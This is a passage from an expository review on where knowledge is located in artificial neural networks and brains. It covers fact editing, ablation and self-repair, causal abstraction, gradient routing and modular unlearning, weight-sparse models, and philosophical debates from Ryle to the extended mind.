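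Wang and Veitch then searched for the best edit to each set of heads, with a method normally used to train whole models. The best edits to the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as retraining the whole model, but the best edits to 16 random heads often did too. Wang and Veitch also tested 24 single heads chosen at random. For five of these, editing the one head worked as well as retraining the whole model, and none of the five stood out in the probing. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage when the model only had to rank fixed answers. The original contrast with random heads probably arose because the same activations were used both to choose the heads and to make the edits.

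Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) located facts differently in *Mechanistic Unlearning* and reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation. They distinguished the stage where a model looks up a fact from the later stage where it turns the fact into an answer. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes at each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose rapidly. They then trained only those layers to make the model give a new answer. For comparison, they trained the same number of weights in components selected by causal tracing or a similar method.

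Both kinds of edit could change the answer to the original question. Edits to the lookup layers held up better when the question became multiple choice, and when the researchers retrained the model on half of the old facts and tested it on the other half. The second test relies on an effect that Hinton and colleagues found in their damaged word network, where relearning some words brought back others. Edits chosen by tracing often did no better than edits to the whole model.

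These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who mostly measured whether the model gave the new answer after an edit. Editing almost any layer can produce that answer. The location of the edit seems to matter more for whether the old fact is still in the model and can be retrieved by asking differently.

### Self-repair

Interventions that remove a component have their own problem, since the rest of the model may respond to its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which ablating one attention layer caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without *dropout*, which randomly silences units during training and so encourages the model to develop backups.

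Some of this compensation may come from late feedforward layers rather than from a backup. The same paper found that these layers tend to lower the score of whichever token is most likely. If an ablation makes that token less likely, they may lower its score less.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual heads in Pythia-1B. Across a million tokens of text, it compared each head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token with the change in that score when the head was ablated. Without compensation, the two would be equal. Self-repair was imperfect but occurred for many heads, including some in the last layer, which have no later layers to compensate for them.

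After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector to a standard size, and this alone can undo part of the loss caused by removing a head. Suppose the vector is (8, 6), one head supplied (3.5, 0) of it, and the score is the first entry divided by the vector's length. The score is 8/10 = 0.8, and the head's share of that is 0.35. Without the head, the vector is (4.5, 6), its length is 7.5, and the score is 0.6. The score has fallen by 0.2 instead of 0.35, so rescaling has offset 43% of the loss, even though no other part of the model has taken over what the head did.

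Self-repair differs from recovery from brain damage in two ways. Lashley's rats needed practice to relearn a habit, while a language model compensates within the same run, with its weights unchanged. Sudden silencing also exaggerated a region's importance in the zebra finches that recovered their song, whereas suddenly removing a head from a language model can hide how important the head is.

A closer parallel is a 2016 experiment, described by Hu and colleagues, on mice preparing to move. When the experimenters briefly silenced a motor area on one side of the brain, its activity was disrupted but recovered quickly after the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the time the mouse had to move, so each side could apparently restore the other. The parallel is still imperfect because the silenced tissue recovered, whereas an ablated attention head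 stays off and other parts of the network compensate.

### Matching an algorithm to directions

Patching a whole vector can show that a location matters without showing what the vector represents there. Causal abstraction, introduced with the Clouseau example, tests the more specific claim that part of the network plays the role of one variable in a simple algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares this to studying the weather or an economy, where scientists look for a few larger variables that explain the outcome of interactions among huge numbers of small ones.

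Suppose a network receives two pairs of shapes and should output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm first computes whether the left pair matches (L = 1 if so, −1 if not), does the same for the right pair (R), and outputs "yes" if L and R are equal. Suppose the network has two hidden units with activations L + R and L − R, and outputs "yes" when the first activation is further from zero than the second.

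We can test for L by swapping its value between two inputs. In one input both pairs match, so the units are at (2, 0), and in the other neither pair matches, so the units are at (−2, 0). The network answers "yes" to both. If we give the first input the L of the second, the left pair should count as different and the right pair as the same, so the algorithm predicts "no".

| What we copy into the first run | Resulting activations | Network's answer |
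|---|---|---|
| First unit | (−2, 0) | Yes |
| Second unit | (2, 0) | Yes |
| The part along the direction (1, 1) | (0, −2) | No |

Only the last swap gives the predicted answer. The state (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1), which comes from L, and (1, −1), which comes from R. Replacing (1, 1) with (−1, −1) changes L without changing R. L is therefore held in the direction (1, 1) rather than in either unit.

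Here we knew the direction in advance. *Distributed alignment search*, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, finds it by optimisation. The researcher assigns each variable a number of axes and starts with some rotation of the activation space. A computer performs many swaps along those axes and adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on new inputs that give the predicted answer.

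### A direction that works by accident

A swap can produce the right answer without locating the variable. For example, suppose a network has three units, u₁, u₂ and u₃, and outputs 2u₂ + u₃. Both u₁ and u₃ hold a value x, which is 1 or −1, and u₂ is always zero. No later layer reads u₁, so the output is x and comes entirely from u₃.

In the run with x = 1, the units are at (1, 0, 1). If we swap in the other run's value along the direction (1, 1, 0), which involves only the first two units, the activations become (0, −1, 1) and the output becomes −2 + 1 = −1, exactly as if we had changed x. But the first unit has no effect on the output, and the second never carries any information about x. The swap has used differences in the first unit to push the second into a state it never normally takes. An optimiser based only on outputs may well select this direction over the third unit.

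Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned about such cases in 2024, calling them an "interpretability illusion". Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that some reasonable explanations would also count as illusions by the same definition. They have a point, since a real representation may extend over units that happen to have no effect. A better warning sign is that the intervention puts the network in a state it doesn't reach by itself. Here the swap produced an activation of −1 in a unit that is otherwise always zero, whereas in the example with the shapes it produced (0, −2), which the network reaches by itself whenever only the right pair matches.

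### When any algorithm fits any network

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, so it can find a variable only if the network represents it along directions. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires that. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the researcher may redescribe each layer's activations in any reversible way, however complicated, before making the swaps. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, provided that:

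- the possible inputs can be listed, as all texts can;
- different inputs never produce the same state in any layer;
- in every layer, some state leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network gives the right answers.

The argument depends largely on the second condition. If every input leaves its own distinct state, a complicated enough map can do the algorithm's computation itself, by recovering the input from the state, calculating the value the algorithm would give to a variable, and putting that value on its own axis. After a swap, the map only has to convert the result into some state that leads to the predicted answer, and the third condition guarantees that there is one.

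This resembles Putnam's argument that a rock matches any automaton, which worked because he could group the rock's states however he liked. Chalmers responded by requiring independent physical parts, but here the map can create the parts too.

Most of these conditions are realistic. Sutter and colleagues also proved that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The proof doesn't show that anyone could find the map in practice, so they tried to find it. Their first network compared pairs in the same way as the example above, with four vectors in place of shapes. With rotations, the match to the natural algorithm became much worse in the third layer, which might suggest that the two variables are in the earlier layers. With a non-linear map, the match was almost perfect in all three layers. In an untrained network, which couldn't do the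 task, the most complicated maps still gave the predicted answer over 80% of the time.

They then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million weights. The two smallest models did not learn the task even with full training.

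An interchange intervention accuracy of 100% is therefore not evidence unless we limit the map, for example by allowing only rotations. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while an eight-layer map was almost perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to see this as support for linear representations but could not justify the inference formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may add something that the model lacks.

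Another possible test is whether the map generalises. The non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained different names from the sentences used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues describe the maps in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and a map that works only for Juana and Kristi does not identify a general variable for who is giving. But the non-linear map did work on new sentences with familiar names, so researchers have to decide how much the test sentences must differ from those used to fit the map.

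If a kind of map works equally well on a network before and after training, its success can't show where training put anything. By that standard, we can learn something about the largest model from the rotations but not from the eight-layer maps. Probes raised the same problem, because a complicated probe could learn the task itself, and researchers never agreed on how much complexity to allow. The theorem gives no reason to doubt a simple map that works on new inputs and fails on an untrained network, but it does mean that a researcher who finds no simple map can't settle the matter by trying more complicated ones.

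### Dividing the weights

All these tests change activations, apart from the edits to facts. In 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed looking for a network's parts in its weights. Their method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights. It looks for a split in which the network uses as few components as possible to process each input, and each component is as simple as possible.

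The two-memory network has a natural split of this kind. Its weights are (1, 0, 1, 0) for the first output and (0, 1, 0, 1) for the second. We could divide them by output, with one row in each component. Both components are simple and they add up to the whole, but each cue requires both. We could also divide the weights by memory, into the two grids we added to build the network. These components are just as simple, but each cue requires only one, so the method should select this split. It would then recover the grids without being given the memories.

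A second method from the same year, *stochastic parameter decomposition*, by Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey, makes intervention part of the search. For each input, it estimates how much each component matters, then removes random amounts of the components it estimates don't matter. If the output changes, the estimate was wrong. This is a more demanding test than ablating one component at a time, because a backup that would hide the loss of a component may be removed along with it.

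Both papers tested their methods mainly on small networks whose workings the researchers already knew. For a large language model, nobody has a known correct answer to compare the results with. The split into components also depends on how the researcher weighs simplicity against the number of components, much as an autoencoder's features depend on the size of its dictionary. Williams and colleagues would add that biologists manage with several ways of dividing an organism, from molecules to organs.

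Even so, dividing the weights can locate stored knowledge in a way that cutting connections cannot. When the weights are split by memory, both components include even the four connections with a weight of zero, although cutting those connections has no effect.

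## Training artificial networks so that contents have known places

Researchers can choose a place for some content in advance and train a network to put it there, instead of searching for it in a finished network. The two-memory network is an example of this.

Ordinary training adjusts every weight according to its *gradient*, which measures how the weight affects the error on an example. If the two-memory network starts with every weight at zero, training produces the same weights as adding outer products, and both memories are spread over all eight weights. We could instead let errors on the first memory change only the weights from inputs 1 and 2, and errors on the second change only the weights from inputs 3 and 4.

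| Weights after training | From input 1 | From input 2 | From input 3 | From input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to output 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary, to output 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Restricted, to output 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Restricted, to output 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Both versions recall both memories exactly. If we delete the last two columns, the ordinary version recalls each memory at half strength. The restricted version still recalls the first memory exactly and outputs (0, 0) for the second.

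The second memory now has a known place, but the squared weights add up to 8 instead of 4, so random noise in the inputs causes output errors about 1.4 times as large. Ordinary training arrives at the smaller weights. It adjusts weights only to reduce output errors, so nothing in it pushes memories into separate places. In a large network, where features share units in superposition, training on many kinds of text also adjusts each weight.

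### Routing the learning signal

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to larger networks. Each piece of training data has a label that determines which parts of the network its gradient can change, while the whole network still processes the data.

In one test, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redrew them. The researchers routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16. A separate decoder that received only the last 16 could redraw 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every 0 to 4. Ordinary training doesn't give such a clean split, since even an encoding trained on only five of the digits carries enough information to redraw the other five well.

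Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single unit of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18 of a language model with 303 million weights. Adding a number to that unit steered the model towards writing about California. The unit also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not routed those words. They call this effect *absorption*. Once a region has learned something useful for related data, it reduces the errors on those data, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them.

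### Removing the region

If a region holds some knowledge, deleting the region should remove that knowledge and little else. Cloud and colleagues tested this in a model with 700 million weights, routing 20 words related to virology to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the model's *loss*, the standard measure of error in predicting text, by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After brief retraining on web text and two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text. The region did hold more of the biology, but the rest of the model had also come to depend on those units.

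*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports the same problem with routing repeated passages to assigned units. The network was worse than an ordinary one even with those units in place, and its general performance became more sensitive to their removal as training went on. Routing controls where a network learns something, but it doesn't stop the network from using the same units for other things.

One remedy is to switch off the assigned weights while the network trains on other text, so that it learns to work without them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Data Filtering* with a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They assigned biology to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. After they deleted these, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model, as did a model trained without any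 articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed after training by a standard method needed only 13 million. The team's own method slowed general learning by the equivalent of 5–6% of the training compute.

### How much leaks out

Labels are never perfect, so some text meant to train only the assigned region trains the whole network. Shilov and colleagues measured this *leakage* in a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish assigned to its own weights. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of these two token counts gives a leakage of 0.7%.

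In the largest model in this test, which had 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models. The unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the Spanish weights, as absorption would predict. But Spanish and English are easier to tell apart than biology and medicine, so leakage may be higher for knowledge that overlaps more.

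Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a similar method on models with up to 5 billion weights. They added small modules to each feedforward layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module should remove the model's knowledge of that subject. They measured what remained as the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same performance. When half the training data had no labels, this share was 60% for the removed subjects, compared with 85% for models trained without the labelled texts on those subjects.

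Much of what remains after removal, as measured by the 60% figure, may not be leakage. In an earlier test on children's stories with complete labels, the figure was 77% for removed topics and 78% for models that had never seen stories on those topics. A model learns a good deal about any subject from general text, so a virology module can hold only what the model wouldn't learn elsewhere. Knowledge of virology as a whole still has no single place in the model.

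With complete labels, removing modules matched the effect of leaving out the data at every size from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and removal worked better in larger models. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, or whether the results hold for the largest models in use.

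### Separate articles in shared units

Separate modules are feasible for subjects but not for individual documents. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with a billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles in a way that let each article be removed separately. Each feedforward layer had 500 units that were active for every article and a pool of 8,000 *sink* units. A random-number generator, seeded with the article's title, chose 100 of the sinks to be active for that article.

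Each sink therefore serves about 75,000 articles, but two articles share only 1.25 sinks on average. This is a distributed code by the 1986 definition, even though we know which sinks each article uses. It resembles the sparse code in which Lettvin's surgeon could remove the representation of a grandmother while barely affecting the representation of anyone else.

No one specified which facts the sinks should store. Ghosal and colleagues explain that training on every article adjusts the shared units, and these adjustments interfere with learning a fact that appears in only one article. The article's sinks face much less interference, so they learn the fact first. Little error then remains for the shared units to learn from, and any trace of the fact in them fades.

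When the researchers switched from an article's own sinks to those of the most similar article, the model mostly lost facts found only in the original article but kept facts that other articles also contained. A model retrained without the article gave similar results. Two standard methods for removing knowledge after training damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. The model with sinks also matched an ordinary one on general language tests.

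This switch doesn't erase anything from the weights. Ghosal and colleagues point out that setting an article's sinks to zero would make the removal permanent. But that would also remove about 1.25% of every other article's sinks, and 55 such deletions would eliminate half the pool. Permanent removal seems practical for only a few articles, not thousands.

### Using known places to test other methods

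The experiments on editing facts left open whether a successful edit had changed the place where the model stored the fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built models in which they could check. They took models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights and trained them further on the email addresses, phone numbers and other details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let training on each group's details change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, assigned to that group.

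The researchers then used existing methods to remove the details and checked which weights changed. A score of 1 means a method's changes perfectly distinguished the correct weights from the others, and 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, although it largely stopped the model from giving the addresses. A simple method that was given the correct locations scored 0.915, and fewer addresses resurfaced after further training. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, the best existing method prevented resurfacing equally well.

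A random scatter of weights is an unusual place for knowledge, so a method that fails to find it there might still find the places that ordinary training creates. Ordinary training does seem to create some. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that setting a tiny fraction of weights to zero stopped ordinary Pythia models from reciting memorised passages, with little effect on other text. In models of up to a billion weights, changing a single attention head could be enough. This shows that recitation depends on those weights, though the passage itself might be stored more widely.

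### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the number of connections to make it difficult to spread a concept over many units. They didn't choose a place for any particular content. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

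They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same general performance. Freezing the circuits instead severely harmed performance, so the models also needed them.

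The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text.

Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This correct prediction about new inputs is good evidence that they understood how the model uses the circuit.

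These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think the models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, and have struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In more complex tasks, concepts were still often spread over several units that also did other jobs. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models could be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

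### Placing related units together

In much of the brain, neighbouring cells respond to similar things. The units of a language model normally have no positions, but Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, gave each layer's units places on a 28 by 28 grid. They added a penalty to training:

spatial loss = ½(1 − corr(r, d))

Here r lists the correlation between the activations of each pair of nearby units, and d lists the inverse of the distance between them. The penalty is lowest when the closest units have the most strongly correlated activations.

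Units that responded more strongly to nouns or to verbs formed clusters, much as in brain scans. The clustering was only moderate among individual units, but became strong when the researchers blurred the activations to imitate a scanner. The model's loss on new text was 3.075, compared with 2.966 without the penalty, which is roughly like choosing among 21.6 equally likely tokens instead of 19.4. The model trained with the penalty did slightly worse on a grammar test and about equally well on a broader set of language tasks. *TopoNets* (2025) reports brain-like layouts in other small language models, also without a large loss in performance.

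The grid affects only training. Shuffling the units' positions in the finished model, without changing their connections, would leave its output the same. A noun cluster is therefore a convenient place to look for units that respond to nouns, but the grid alone doesn't show that the model uses the cluster as a whole. *Topoformer* (2025) gives position a larger role by using local connections in the model's attention layers.

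### Proposals for localist models and hardware

Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs A Mathematical Framework for Dynamic Locality Control*, proposes a "locality dial" for language models. The designer divides the input into blocks, such as entities and expressions of time, and adds a training penalty that pushes an attention head's weights towards zero outside one block. Diederich argues for this mathematically, assuming that tokens in the right block beat all others by a margin δ in the scores that determine attention. Diederich concludes that a wrong block then receives at most e^(−δ/τ) of the attention, where the temperature τ controls how sharply attention favours the highest scores.

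This bound leaves out the number of competing tokens. If e^(δ/τ) is 200 and one right token competes with 100 wrong ones, the bound is 0.5%, but the wrong tokens can receive a third of the attention. *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (Diederich, 2025) adds the number of tokens to the formula but then returns to the simpler bound for large margins, where the same example refutes it. The error hardly matters at the suggested localist settings, which make e^(−δ/τ) about two billionths. More seriously, the argument assumes the margin, and only an experiment could show whether training a useful model produces one.

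The second paper also proposes adding new blocks when the existing ones leave attention too diffuse. In both papers, the dial is supposed to work after training as well. But the penalty affects the weights only during training, so only the temperature could change how local attention is in a finished model. Even perfectly concentrated attention would show which tokens a head draws on but wouldn't show which units represent a concept.

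Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue for changing the hardware. They start from models that are easy to interpret because they keep features apart, such as one that adds up a separate function of each input:

y = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

They suggest that hardware whose parts can each do more, but exchange little information, would favour similarly localised models. They support this with an analogy and a survey of possible hardware. The nearest thing to a demonstration they cite is Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which penalises long connections and made small networks more modular with a slight loss in performance. But it ran on ordinary hardware, and the researchers assigned the neurons' positions.

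The analogy is weak, because the additive model's formula keeps its inputs separate on any computer. Brains are the paper's example of hardware with slow, limited communication between parts, but a mouse's brain still spreads a single fear memory over many regions.

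## Philosophical arguments over whether the where-question has an answer

Even if neuroscientists had a complete record of one person's brain activity and knew the effect of changing any part of it, philosophers would still disagree about whether this showed where the person's thoughts and memories are. Some hold that thoughts and memories are not the sort of thing that has a place. Others hold that the question has no answer below a certain level of detail, or that the answer can include things outside the body, such as a notebook. Still others see the search for locations as ordinary science, in which a wrong answer can lead to a better one.

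### Looking for the University

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) describes a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and playing fields and then asks where the University is. The University is the way these are organised, but the visitor expects another institution alongside them. Ryle calls this a *category mistake*, because it treats something of one logical type as if it belonged to another. He thought most philosophers and psychologists since Descartes had made a similar mistake by treating the mind as a place where a second, hidden series of events accompanies what the body does.

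A clown who trips on purpose may move just as a clumsy person does. Ryle argues that the audience admires the tripping itself, as the exercise of a skill, rather than an extra act inside the clown's head. He holds that a skill is a disposition, like the brittleness of glass, rather than an act. A camera can't record the clown's skill separately from the tripping, but that doesn't mean the skill is hidden somewhere else.

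Imagined sounds look like a harder case, since people say that a tune is running "in my head". Ryle considers this a metaphor, because no surgeon could find a little orchestra in there. A passenger who imagines "Rule Britannia" to the rhythm of a train says that the tune is in the head partly because it isn't in the carriage, where everyone could hear it. Ryle concludes that the mind is "not even a metaphorical 'place'". He writes that the chessboard, the judge's bench and the football field are among its places, because people act intelligently or stupidly there.

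Someone could accept all of this and still ask where the University keeps its record of a particular student's degree, since that record is a physical thing in a filing cabinet or on a computer. Similarly, glass is brittle because of how its atoms are bonded, and those bonds have locations even if the brittleness doesn't. Ryle's argument counts against looking for a part that contains the mind or a skill as an extra item, but it leaves all four readings of the where-question open because they concern physical states and parts.

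### What brains do and what people do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* rejects the widespread view that philosophers absorbed the best of Ryle's lessons long ago. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, Bennett and Hacker (2003) argue that neuroscientists haven't absorbed them, because they stopped believing in an immaterial mind but now attribute its functions to the brain. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book criticizes Francis Crick for holding that the brain believes things and David Marr for holding that it represents information, among others.

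Bennett and Hacker reply that only a whole animal can perceive or think, and that the brain makes this possible but doesn't do it. They call the mistake of saying that a brain perceives or thinks the *mereological fallacy*, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Smit and Hacker, in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, admit that it isn't strictly a fallacy, because the mistake is to misapply a word, not to draw an invalid conclusion.

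Glock (2020), in *Minds, Brains, and Capacities*, accepts the complaint but thinks it has little to do with parts and wholes. Some psychological words apply to parts, since a person's hand can hurt. Bennett and Hacker also object to ascribing psychological states to plants and computers, which aren't parts of animals. Glock therefore takes the real charge to be a category mistake. On this view, "Mary's brain believes it" is meaningless rather than false, because a brain isn't the kind of thing that can have beliefs.

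The where-question also arises for pain. Bennett and Hacker hold that the pain of a cut foot is in the foot. John Searle asked about people who feel pain in a foot they have lost. A philosophy blog's *Book Review* of their exchange explains that Bennett and Hacker placed such a pain where the foot would have been. Searle found this ridiculous, because the pain might then be under a bed sheet with no body around it, and concluded that pain can only be in the brain. The distinction between vehicle and content suggests that each side is partly right. The pain represents the trouble as being in the foot, and this location is part of its content and can be wrong. The vehicle is in the nervous system whether or not there is a foot.

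Bennett and Hacker come closest to denying that the where-question has an answer when they discuss memory. They call it a conceptual mistake to think that the brain can store memories as the strengths of synaptic connections. They include Bennett himself among the scientists who have made this mistake. If they are right, no part of the brain carries a memory, and researchers studying memory traces have been looking for something that couldn't exist.

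Their approach to the mind, which Glock shares, suggests a way to avoid this conclusion. It treats the mind as a set of abilities, and an ability isn't an object that can be stored. But Glock distinguishes an ability from its *vehicle*, the physical structure that enables its owner to exercise it. In Anthony Kenny's example, alcohol is the vehicle of whisky's power to make people drunk. It would be odd to ask where in the bottle the power is, but a chemist can find the alcohol. Similarly, "the memory is stored in these synapses" may be a loose claim about the vehicle of an ability to remember, and such a claim can be true.

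The physiologist Denis Noble proposes a useful test in the foreword to Bennett and Hacker's book. When scientists use a word in a new way, we should imagine someone asserting the opposite and ask whether any experiment could decide between the two claims. Noble doubts that an experiment could decide whether the brain makes representative maps. But some claims about vehicles do pass the test, such as the claim that the cells Ramirez and colleagues tagged in mice stood for a particular chamber. If that had been false, the mice should not have come to fear that chamber.

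In *Where Is My Mind?*, Gamboa (2024) accepts that neuroscientists have evidence for localised functions but denies that this is evidence for localised minds. A surgeon who knows which tissue a patient's speech depends on doesn't need to know whether the patient's thoughts are in that tissue. Gamboa argues that nothing of practical or scientific importance depends on where thoughts are, and that mental phenomena could be real and useful in explanations without having a location.

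This position allows definite answers to all four readings, as long as the answers are about functions and vehicles. It conflicts with the view that a mental state is identical to a brain state, because on that view the mental state is wherever the brain state is. Neuroscientists can't settle this disagreement by learning more about which tissue does what, since both sides can accept every such finding.

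Grush (2016), in *Some puzzles concerning relations between minds, brains, and bodies*, develops a thought experiment of Dennett's in which surgeons move someone's brain to a vat and replace every severed nerve connection with a radio link, so that brain and body affect each other exactly as before. The body then goes for a walk. If the mind is the brain, it stays in the vat. If the mind is something the brain constructs, such as a story or a model of the person, its location is less clear, because a map doesn't have to be in the territory it describes. On either view, the brain states that carry the person's memories are in the vat, so we can know where those states are without knowing where the mind is.

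### A red spot that turns green

In 1992 Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne argued that some questions about the place and time of conscious experience have no answer. One of their main examples was an illusion that Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau had studied in the 1970s. A red spot appears for 150 milliseconds. After a 50-millisecond gap, a green spot appears a short distance away for another 150 milliseconds. People report seeing a single spot that moves and abruptly turns green about halfway across.

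The brain couldn't have had information about the change to green until the green spot appeared, so it must have filled in the movement afterwards. Dennett and Kinsbourne compared two accounts of how it might do this. They called one *Stalinesque*, after show trials that present false evidence from the start, and the other *Orwellian*, after the officials in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* who rewrite records of past events.

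| Time in milliseconds | On the screen | Stalinesque account | Orwellian account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–150 | Red spot | The brain registers red, but the person isn't yet conscious of it | The person consciously sees a still red spot |
| 200–350 | Green spot | The brain registers green and adds the movement | The person consciously sees a still green spot |
| Afterwards | Nothing | The person consciously sees a moving spot change colour | The brain replaces the memory with one of a moving spot that changed colour |

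In both accounts, the person sincerely reports the same thing. Asking people to press a button as soon as they see red wouldn't show which account is right. A defender of the Orwellian account could take a quick press as evidence that the person had consciously seen a red spot, but a defender of the Stalinesque account could say that the brain had triggered the press before the person saw anything.

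Dennett and Kinsbourne concluded that there is no fact about which account is correct. They accepted that the brain registers each colour and position at a definite place and time. But they argued that there is no further event, at an exact place and moment, in which the result enters consciousness, because the brain has no central spot where everything has to arrive.

They compared this to the end of the War of 1812. British and American officials signed a peace treaty in Europe on 24 December 1814, but the news had not reached New Orleans by 8 January, when the two armies fought a major battle there. We can say when each official and general learned of the treaty, but asking for the exact moment when the British Empire learned of it seems pointless.

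Dennett and Kinsbourne also distinguished the time a brain state represents from the time when it occurs. The brain can represent the spot as turning green halfway across even if it forms that representation only after the green spot has appeared, just as a novelist can write the first chapter last.

Their argument is about which brain state carries a conscious content, and it applies to intervals of a fraction of a second. It gives no reason to doubt that an observer could decode green from a particular group of cells at a particular moment, or that the person needed those cells to see green.

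Critics objected that two accounts can differ even if nobody can tell which is true. In one, the person briefly experiences a still green spot, and in the other, they never do. A good theory of which brain states are conscious might settle the matter by showing whether the early state was conscious. Dennett and Kinsbourne could answer that researchers would have to test any such theory against people's reports, which fit both accounts. The objection seems to show that Dennett and Kinsbourne haven't proved there is no fact about which account is true, though it gives little reason to expect one.

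The philosopher Thomas Polger has criticised a different step, from the finding that mental processes are spread out in the brain to conclusions about the nature of the mind. Caution is reasonable here, because something spread out can still have a definite location. A general election takes place in thousands of polling stations, and officials have a list of them. The puzzle about the coloured spots would also remain if everything happened in one place. If a single cell registered both spots, we could still ask whether the person was conscious of the cell's first state and then forgot.

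### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that some mental states extend beyond the body. Vold recounts their best-known example in *The What And Where Of Mental States*. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he relies on and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays. The notebook plays the role for Otto that memory plays for Inga, so it should count as part of his belief. Their argument relies on the *parity principle*, which says that if we would count a process as cognitive when it happened in the head, we should also count it as cognitive when it happens outside.

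Three of the four readings are easy to apply to Otto's notebook. Anyone who can read can decode the address from it, Otto needs it to find the museum, and he uses it. Philosophers disagree about whether the notebook carries his belief or is only a tool he consults.

Adams and Aizawa, in *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, accept the parity principle, because they agree that being inside the head is not what makes a process cognitive. They even allow that a person with synthetic light-sensitive cells in the eyes might have cognitive processes that extend beyond the living organism. But they accuse many defenders of extended minds of confusing a cause of thinking with a part of it, which they call the *coupling-constitution fallacy*. For example, the expansion of the metal strip in a thermostat is closely linked to the temperature of the room, but it doesn't follow that the expansion extends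 into the room.

They bring this charge against Robert Wilson, who described people solving a puzzle by sliding wooden blocks around and suggested that the thinking isn't contained inside them. The charge seems fair if Wilson has no further reason for counting the blocks as part of the thinking. It is less effective against Clark and Chalmers's example, which depends on Otto's notebook having the same role as Inga's memory, not just on its connection to Otto.

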